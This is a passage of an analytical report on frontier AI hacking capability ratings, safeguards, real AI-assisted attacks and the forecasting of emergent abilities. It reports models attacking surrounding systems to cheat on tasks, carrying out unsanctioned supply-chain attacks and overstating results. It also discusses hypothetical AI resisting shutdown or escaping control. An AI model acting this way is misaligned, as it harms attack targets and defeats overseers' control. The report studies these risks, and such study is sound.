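The forum acknowledges that developers have not agreed on what some key terms in these thresholds mean, including how much help counts as "significant" and which defenses make a target well protected. It advises them to base a rating on several kinds of evidence, since no single test is likely to be conclusive. The abilities it considers most telling are planning an attack, finding new zero-days, developing complex malware, gaining wider access within a system, and attacking a hardened target alone.

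Testers can assess a model's hacking ability with puzzles that have a hidden "flag" to capture, simulated networks, standard benchmarks and probing by human experts. They can also run controlled trials in which some people have AI help and others do not. Of these methods, only a trial directly measures what a novice gains, but OpenAI's published assessments of GPT-5.2's and Astra's hacking ability do not include one. The omission matters more for thresholds about novices than for OpenAI's Critical level, where the model has to work without people.

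### From below High to Critical

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI rated its GPT-5.2 models below High. The main model completed six of nine simulated network attacks, one fewer than an earlier OpenAI coding model. OpenAI also tested the models with capture-the-flag puzzles and a benchmark of flaws in web applications. It warned that even excellent results on all three tests would not justify a High rating. The puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, the benchmark covers only one type of software, and the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt the attack.

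The first model rated High arrived within about three months, and OpenAI dates it to February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that OpenAI developed safeguards for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model released that month, and extended them in March to GPT-5.4, the first general-purpose model to have them. GPT-5.6 Sol was still rated High in the summer. By September, OpenAI had retired both the puzzles and the web benchmark because its models had become too good at them.

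The night before the 7 August warning about Astra, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of tests that it could not rule out Critical capability. It slowed work on the model in response. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating 25 days later.

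This fits part of the definition of a runaway gain. OpenAI detected the ability before release, and its framework had described the Critical level well in advance. But in December the company had given no public sign that it expected a model to reach that level within nine months. When one did, the company had to delay parts of its development while it strengthened the safeguards.

### The evidence behind the Critical rating

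Astra's most striking score was 100% on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in a browser component and measures how far it can get towards a working exploit. This is also one of its least informative scores, because OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it may be inflated, as the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and exploited that instead.

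OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, although nobody had asked it to look for new flaws. The drop from 100% on the first version to 39% shows how misleading the first score was, but Astra still succeeded more than three times as often as the previous model.

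Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, provides outside evidence in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. It worked with OpenAI, and its FrontierCyber tests used real software and devices with no planted flaws. The table combines Irregular's results with OpenAI's and with figures from noze.

| Test | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, recent flaws | Exploiting flaws too new to be in the training data | 39.0% | 11.5% |
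| ExploitGym | Turning 869 known flaws into working exploits | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Working out how a program functions without its source code, first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Breaking through software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attacking current software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carrying out long attacks with many stages | 59% | 27% |
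| Evasion | Avoiding detection | 52% | 51% |

The expert-led assessments probably mattered more to the rating. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, ordinary research tools and the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system. Experts watched for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the test copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. OpenAI says the finished attack could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and, within 12 hours, built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

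These impressive results fit the first of OpenAI's two Critical criteria fairly well, but it is less clear that they meet it fully. The criterion requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, whereas OpenAI describes two expert-led successes. Irregular found zero-days in targets including a widely used database and a modern mobile device, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In its own browser test, an important layer of protection was switched off. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

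The two assessments may differ because OpenAI gave the model more time and more helpers, or because the testers mean different things by "hardened". The forum had warned about inconsistent definitions seven months earlier. OpenAI was probably right to choose the higher rating, since waiting for more successes would have meant continuing with weaker safeguards. But the rating does not prove that Astra can break into almost any well-protected system.

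The evidence is also uneven across the skills that OpenAI identified in severe attacks. Astra is much better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws and at carrying out long operations, but Irregular found almost no improvement in avoiding detection. A laboratory attack can succeed without stealth because nobody is trying to stop it. The operating-system exploit also requires the attacker to have some access to the machine already. None of the published tests shows how Astra would perform against a large organisation whose security staff were watching, and OpenAI would need a real organisation's consent to run that test on it.

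Irregular's difficulty grades are another reason to be careful with the totals. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved about 15% of each. If the grades reflected how hard the challenges are for a model, both models' success rates should have fallen steadily from easy to hard. People evidently cannot predict very well which hacking tasks will be difficult for an AI, and this makes it harder to say how far a model is from the next level.

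### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company has ever "broadly deployed", so the limits covered its advanced cyber uses, not the whole model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could ask for defensive work such as secure code review, while OpenAI blocked exploit creation. A small group of testers had broader access, which OpenAI planned to extend to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

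The system card reports that Astra, under the restrictions on standard access, completed 2.4% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker could use the same output. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that the restrictions will also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies.

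OpenAI considered three catastrophes when it designed the safeguards: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It judged each case by whether Astra reduced the skill, time, money or effort an attacker would need. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate monitoring systems are supposed to catch what the model lets through. Four outside companies tried to defeat the combined safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find new ways to get help with exploits, which it says it has since addressed.

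The evidence about unrequested attacks is less reassuring. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test in which a model could cheat on a very difficult hacking task by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software or services it relies on. A model can evidently learn to avoid one forbidden shortcut and still take another, so Astra's perfect result on OpenAI's test should carry limited weight.

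### Anthropic withholds Mythos, Moonshot filters its data

Anthropic faced a similar decision in April, five months before Astra's release, and was more restrictive. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reports that the company gave Mythos Preview, its most capable model, only to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

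*Section 3*, an unofficial summary of Mythos Preview's system card, says the model could attack small company networks with weak security, no active defences and little monitoring. It completed a simulated corporate attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed on a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. Some of these limits may not have lasted. In May, Tech Jack Solutions reported figures it could not confirm from a later UK test, in which Mythos completed an industrial simulation in about three of ten attempts.

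Other developers were close behind. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in two of ten attempts. Withholding Mythos therefore gave defenders some extra time, but probably not much.

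The comparison suggests that a formal threshold does not necessarily make a company more careful. Anthropic kept its model from the public despite having no cyber threshold, while OpenAI, which had the most detailed cyber thresholds of the major developers, released a Critical model to a broad audience after about four weeks of extra work. OpenAI's framework made its decision easier for outsiders to examine, since the company had to say which level the model had reached and why its safeguards were good enough. Anthropic later moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Axios reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, which one of the company's executives described as "deliberately more conservative".

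The Chinese company Moonshot tried to weaken the ability itself by removing cyberattack material from the training data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. That is about five sixths of the 57.5-point gain it would otherwise have made.

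This is probably because a model does not need to study attacks to become good at them. Finding a flaw takes much the same skill as understanding and correcting a complicated program, and every developer wants its models to do that well. A company could remove more material, but this would eventually make the model worse at ordinary programming.

Filtering still makes sense for Moonshot because it published the model's weights in November. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor users or close their accounts, and others can train it to stop refusing requests. Restoring knowledge that was filtered out is harder, although someone with enough attack material and computing power could presumably put much of it back. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions would not work for such a model because they depend on the developer keeping control of it.

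### Attacks that have already happened

The best-documented early case predates all of these ratings. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic believed was backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a handful of important decisions. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team can run roughly five to ten times as many operations.

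The group relied mostly on openly available security tools rather than custom malware, so a test of malware writing would have missed most of what made Claude useful. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output. The attack was close to the third kind of threat, a largely automated attack, and it used a model much weaker than Astra. The group was skilled and well funded, and most thresholds hardly mention attackers of that kind.

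CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that on 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

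Japan's figures suggest a very steep increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is nearly eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts reports rather than AI-assisted attacks, and one breach at a company that serves hundreds of others could produce many reports at once. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

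The British agency's findings fit OpenAI's High level better than its Critical level, so they don't confirm the Critical rating. The agency saw mostly familiar attacks on poorly protected targets, whereas Critical is about new exploits and new strategies against hardened ones. High is partly about removing the limits on how many attacks people can carry out. For now, the larger danger seems to come from cheap models that make ordinary attacks plentiful. Restrictions on Astra may prevent worse attacks, but they don't affect those models.

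The absence of known Critical-level attacks is only weak evidence that none has happened. An attacker with a valuable zero-day has good reason to use it quietly, and investigators often cannot tell whether AI helped to find it.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws, often with better access than attackers have. A software company has its own source code, can search it before releasing a product, and can repair a flaw for all its customers at once. If the company finds and fixes a flaw first, an attacker with an equally good model can't exploit it.

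There is good evidence that AI can help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also says that companies are releasing fixes much faster. It believes that AI could eventually give defenders a lasting advantage, partly because models can write new software with far fewer flaws.

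That may be right for browsers, which have expert staff and update themselves automatically. It is harder to believe for a hospital or a water company with old equipment that it cannot easily switch off. The software's maker can write a patch in a day, but the customer may take months to install it, and in the meantime attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model the patch along with the flaw. Astra's score of 39% on recent flaws suggests that the time customers can safely wait before installing a patch is getting shorter.

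Access is also uneven. The Frontier Model Forum points out that small organisations, which often have the weakest security, may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements. Attackers do not need anyone's approval to use an open model. Giving trusted defenders a head start helps only if they can use it before similar models spread. Anthropic said in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

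The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly organisations can fix the flaws that models find. The British agency judged that ordinary good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it had seen, which is encouraging because it means most defenders do not need a frontier model to protect themselves. But much of that practice was standard advice long before 2026, and many organisations had still not followed it when AI made attacking them cheaper.

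## Whether new abilities appear gradually or suddenly

A developer that could predict a model's abilities before training it would have time to prepare safeguards, even if progress were very fast. Researchers can fairly accurately predict a model's error at guessing the next piece of text, but since 2022 they have argued about whether abilities change as smoothly as this error does.

### How a scaling law predicts error

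A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training computing power. Researchers train a range of small models, fit the formula to their errors, and use it to predict the error of a much larger one. The most widely used version is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. The fitted exponents α and β measure how quickly the error falls as N and D grow, respectively. E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is not fully predictable.

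The loss measures how much probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 means that this probability was typically about 11%, and a loss of 2.0 means about 14%. Computing power is roughly proportional to N × D. If both exponents were 0.3, a developer who divided extra computing power evenly between a bigger model and more data would cut the removable part of the loss by 29% with ten times the computing power, and by half with a hundred times. (The exponents are invented, but real gains diminish in the same way.)

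Researchers can miss a scaling law if they try too few combinations of training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for one in models with 4 million to 34 million weights, tiny by current standards. When they tried only four combinations at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate far beyond the models they have trained.

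Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave a developer unsure about particular abilities, because the loss is an average over a very large amount of text. If a skill affects one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. A model could go from useless to excellent at the skill without any visible change in the loss curve.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

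*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern at 68 billion. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better.

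Experts can misjudge why a model fails at a task. The largest GPT-3 model failed at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later succeeded at the task without a major change of design.

Wei and colleagues thought such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and that further scaling might bring more of them. If so, a dangerous ability might appear in the same way. But they found that on six of the tasks, among the models that failed, the larger ones gave the right answers more probability than the smaller ones did, an improvement the scores did not reflect.

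In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that observation into a general objection. They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every step is right, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L

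For an answer with ten steps, this gives:

| Accuracy on each step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a model's average rises from 8 correct steps out of 10 to 9.9, a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees it go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they are not, but real scores followed roughly the same pattern.

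Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets 60% of steps right will produce a perfect ten-step answer about 0.6% of the time. On a test with 100 questions, it will more often than not score zero and appear to have no ability at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the models improved smoothly instead of in jumps. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two metrics. One requires the answer to match the right one exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option above all the others. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image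 models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models strictly.

This is good evidence that many of the jumps came from how performance was measured, but it doesn't show that all of them did. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went much further with the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments don't support that claim, because they concern tasks that researchers had already chosen and models that already existed.

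### When harm also needs every step

The metric argument is less reassuring if real-world success is also all or nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that this may be true of the measure policymakers care about. For example, an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station has not shut it down. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that choosing a metric partly means deciding what counts as mastering a task.

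The simulated corporate attack described earlier has 32 steps, and GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. If the steps were independent, a model with a 95% success rate on each step would complete the attack about that often. At 98% per step, it would succeed in about half its attempts. A gain of three percentage points per step might look like routine progress, but it would more than double the chance of completing the whole attack.

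This reply is right about only some kinds of harm, because attackers can often try again. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and can attempt every step twice, it completes all ten steps 66% of the time rather than 11%. If it has to restart the whole attack after a mistake, 20 attempts still give it a 90% chance of at least one success. A person can also take over at the steps where the model is weak, as the attackers using Claude Code did in 2025. In these cases the danger starts well before the strict score jumps, and it grows more gradually. The sharp curve fits best where one mistake ruins the whole attack, for example by alerting the defenders.

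A sharp jump can also be predictable. If developers know which steps an attack requires and can measure a model's success rate on each, they can calculate when the whole chain will start to work. But their estimates for each step need to be very accurate. If they forecast a 95% success rate per step, they will expect a 60% chance of completing ten steps. If the true rate is 93% or 97%, the chance is 48% or 74%, and the error grows with the length of the chain. They may also have overlooked a step or a different route with fewer steps.

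### Jumps that better metrics do not remove

Some jumps still appear when researchers change the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. On eight tasks, the models improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved.

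Du and colleagues then scored the exam questions with a continuous measure, the probability that a model gave to the right option, and the threshold remained. Snell and colleagues also found a threshold on two tests when they used probabilities. However, Du and colleagues found that another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the threshold, although they argue that this need not reflect progress on the task.

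Real jumps could plausibly occur because a model sometimes acquires a new mechanism during training. The best-studied mechanism is the induction head, which lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen. When a name reappears in a text, the induction head finds what followed it the first time and predicts the same continuation. It depends on a simpler component that tracks which token came before each position. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed at that point, and the models became much better at using earlier parts of a text.

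*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a sensible standard for claims that an ability appeared suddenly. Such claims are stronger if the jump still appears with a different metric, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are analyzed separately, and if researchers can identify the mechanism behind it. Induction heads do well by this standard. Researchers have examined few of the abilities on the 2022 list this thoroughly, and nobody has published such an examination of a dangerous ability.

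Chance also affects when a jump occurs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each of several model sizes. Runs of the same size differed only in their random starting conditions, yet the same ability appeared at different points, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models learning to add fell into two groups, one that could handle longer numbers than it had trained on and one that mostly could not. Depending on which run a researcher picked at each size, the results could show a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

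The gradual and sudden views could both be partly right, because the probability that a model acquires an ability may rise smoothly with scale even though each individual model either acquires it or doesn't. But a frontier developer can afford only one full-sized run, so it could still be surprised by the result even if it had forecast that probability accurately.

### Three ways to predict an ability

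Loss thresholds suggest a simple way to forecast when an ability will appear. A scaling law predicts the loss of the next model, and if an ability tends to appear at a loss of 2.2, the developer knows when to expect it. But researchers have found these thresholds by watching models cross them, so they have none for an ability that no model has yet shown. A threshold also applies only to models trained on the same data, because losses measured on different collections of text can't be compared directly.

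In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied about 100 existing models instead of training new ones. They found that scores on standard tests rise and fall together, so that three underlying factors account for about 97% of the differences between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, accounts for nearly 80% alone. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these factors to performance on a harder task. Results from a few widely spaced models can look like a jump, but results from dozens of models show the curve.

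The method passed some fairly demanding tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones, including GPT-4's performance as an agent. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newly released models. The predictions were good on several supposedly emergent tasks. However, the method needs some models that already do slightly better than chance. It also needs public scores from many models, which a frontier company won't have for an ability that only its newest model shows.

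Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model still scores no better than random guessing. They fine-tuned small models, training them further on the task itself, and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more training examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples and extrapolated back to zero to estimate how strong a model must be to have the ability without fine-tuning.

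Using only models with 3 billion weights, researchers correctly predicted when larger ones would start to succeed on four tests. They could predict this up to about four times ahead in computing power on two of the tests, but only about twice ahead on the other two. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, better algorithms and more chips together have the same effect as multiplying computing power by nine. At that rate, a fourfold lead gives about seven and a half months of warning, and a twofold lead gives less than four. If AI doubled the pace of progress, both would halve. That is enough time to add some safeguards, but probably not those that take longest to build.

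Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extrapolated across a thousandfold increase in computing power. Those forecasts covered tasks on which smaller models had already begun to succeed. Prediction is therefore much easier once an ability has started to appear, but developers most need the warning before then.

### How often the predictions fail

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance on a task follows a simple curve as the loss falls. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, it got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or showed no trend.

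Details that seem minor can also change the result. On one test of common sense, models in one study improved and then got worse, while models in another followed a smooth upward curve. The two studies shared some training data but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. In another case, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether researchers measured the loss on computer code or on ordinary web text.

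Performance on some of the 61% of tasks outside the 39% figure may still be predictable, since the "jump" category includes S-shaped curves of the kind that Ruan and colleagues could predict. Lourie and his 2025 co-authors also say that better techniques might solve some of these problems. In a 2026 study, Lourie and colleagues showed that this was true for predicting loss, where careful tuning recovered laws that others had missed. They did not solve the problem of predicting abilities. They relied on earlier evidence that models with the same loss and training data have the same abilities, and they acknowledged that those abilities may be hard to know in advance.

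AI systems do not seem to be much better at this kind of forecasting. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the rest of a training run from its early part. Across the data sources, none did better than assuming that the latest score would not change. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did improve on that assumption when given several runs of the same task, but a developer with a single large run does not have that evidence.

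### Forecasting one training run at a time

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when the ability to copy repeated patterns with induction heads would appear in a particular training run. Howe monitored the simpler component that forms first, which tracks the previous token, and used it as an early warning.

Howe trained 45 very small models on an artificial language. Thirty had the same design and differed only in their random starting conditions. The other 15 could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. These 15 made it possible to check for false alarms, and there were none. In the other 30 runs, the alarm went off about 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. A simpler alarm based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about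 50 steps' notice, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the rule before training new models. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider model and less repetition, and in nine of ten runs with a new language. Howe then looked for cases where the rule would fail, and found some. In a language where tracking the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off falsely in all ten blocked models. Combining the alarm with early signs of copying removed these errors. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability.

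Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came after about 84% of the training needed for the ability to appear. The rule held in all five runs of a third blind test, which used a new learning rate. If the same proportion held for a frontier model, which nobody has shown, the alarm for an ability due on day 60 of training would come around day 51.

Howe doesn't claim that the method works for frontier models, and gives several reasons:

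- Researchers know what precedes an induction head, but not what precedes most of the abilities they worry about.
- A frontier developer has one run, with no collection of similar runs or blocked models to measure false alarms against.
- A change in the training method can invalidate the timing, so the developer would have to check the alarm again after each such change.
- Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84%, or whether it is the same for other abilities and designs.

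The first reason is the most serious, because a developer can't watch for the early stages of deception or hacking ability without knowing what they look like inside a model. The second might be easier to deal with, because a company could deliberately train smaller models that lack a given ability. Howe did all this work on a single consumer graphics card, so frontier companies could afford to try it on a larger scale.

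*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) also reports correctly predicting when induction would appear in all six models tested, with a typical error of 5%. Five of the six were fairly easy tests, because they were variants of the models used to fit the rule, and Howe found that models from this family with the same basic training setup acquire induction at almost the same point. The rule also closely fit a model from a different family, but this rule, too, covers only one well-understood ability.

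### Abilities added after pretraining

Scaling laws for pretraining leave out much of what now makes models more capable, because developers add reinforcement learning, tools and longer thinking time after pretraining. Two copies of a model can therefore have the same pretraining loss but very different abilities.

Suppose the model in the ten-step example gets 90% of steps right, and its developer trains it to check its work, so that it notices and corrects half its mistakes. Its accuracy per step rises to 95%, and its chance of a perfect answer rises from 35% to 60%, although its pretraining loss has not changed. A tool that performs some of the steps without error would have a similar effect.

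Fine-tuning can also make an ability appear earlier. Snell and colleagues often needed only a few hundred examples to get models that had scored no better than chance on a task to succeed at it. They used this to forecast the abilities of larger models, but it also means that a model below the predicted threshold for a dangerous ability can still acquire it with little fine-tuning.

The added techniques may have thresholds of their own. Wei and colleagues reported that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion weights. Ruan and colleagues still predicted, using only weak models, how much this technique would help stronger models on mathematical word problems. That is encouraging, but reinforcement learning, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights, often over many rounds, and its results depend on the developer's choice of tasks and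 scoring. Snell and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning on one task will predict the performance of agents, which have to combine many skills.

### Approximate continuity and the sharp left turn

Developers have to plan without a reliable forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability will not leap far ahead if computing power, data and research effort increase only gradually. If that is right, each model will be similar enough to the one before it for developers to test their safeguards and fix any faults before the next model.

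DeepMind assumes that capabilities grow gradually as inputs increase, but not necessarily over time. It considers it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, which would leave very little time to react. Developers can also interrupt this gradual growth by making a large change between one model and the next. DeepMind therefore sees a need for foresight even if there are no true jumps.

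*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts a much less gradual change. In this "sharp left turn", an AI system becomes very good at tasks far outside its training while the training that made it safe stops working. This doesn't require recursive self-improvement, just as humans didn't need to be able to redesign their own brains to outperform other animals.

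The argument depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Many kinds of training reward the same habits of accurate, useful thinking, so a system that acquires those habits can apply them to new subjects. Soares thinks nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those of its developers. The main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and humans evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped them do so. Once humans were intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception. Similarly, a system might accept being shut down throughout training but resist once it was capable enough to see that shutdown would interfere with its goals.

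Readers objected that evolution may be a poor guide. One argued that any successful alignment method will exploit some difference between AI training and evolution, so Soares needs to show which differences matter. For instance, developers can foresee problems and change the training, whereas evolution could not. The same reader asked why a system would begin pursuing its own goals with determination before or around the time it became superhuman at science. If the scientific skill came much earlier, people could use it to work on alignment first.

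Others argue the reverse, that alignment generalises further than ability does, and *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, sets out their case. The argument has some merit, since a model trained on a great deal of human writing can often judge what people would want even for tasks it could not carry out itself. But Soares is worried about what a system will pursue, and a system could understand human wishes perfectly without acting on them. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

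Progress since 2022 fits DeepMind's assumption better than it fits a single leap in general ability. Models have improved a great deal, but unevenly, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached Critical in hacking while it was still at High in AI research. Soares's narrower claim that safe behaviour may not carry over to new situations has some support. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect result on OpenAI's test for unrequested attacks but misbehaved in the British government's simulations, and it did not need a sudden gain in ability to do so. Soares's full prediction is hard to test, because he does not count the good behaviour of today's models as evidence against it, and he admits that most sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late.

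A system's behaviour can also change suddenly while its abilities improve gradually. Suppose that escaping human control takes ten steps, and that a system with bad goals will try only if it expects to succeed. At 80% accuracy per step, it would have an 11% chance of success and might well keep cooperating. At 99%, it would have a 90% chance. Even if its accuracy rose smoothly between those levels, its developers would see good behaviour until the first attempt. Measuring its ability at each step would give them a better chance of warning than waiting to see whether it tried.

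## How well trends and expert forecasts have predicted progress

Forecasters have predicted overall progress in AI better than they have predicted single abilities. They either extrapolate from past results or ask experts when they expect AI to reach a milestone. Some of these forecasts can now be checked, and most of the recent ones underestimated progress.

### How METR measures a time horizon

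METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 16-hour horizon does not mean the model can run for 16 hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out.

METR collects tasks, mainly in software and research, and times people doing them or estimates how long they would take. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

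chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, H is the horizon, and β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks, so the tasks it could do reliably would be much shorter than its horizon.

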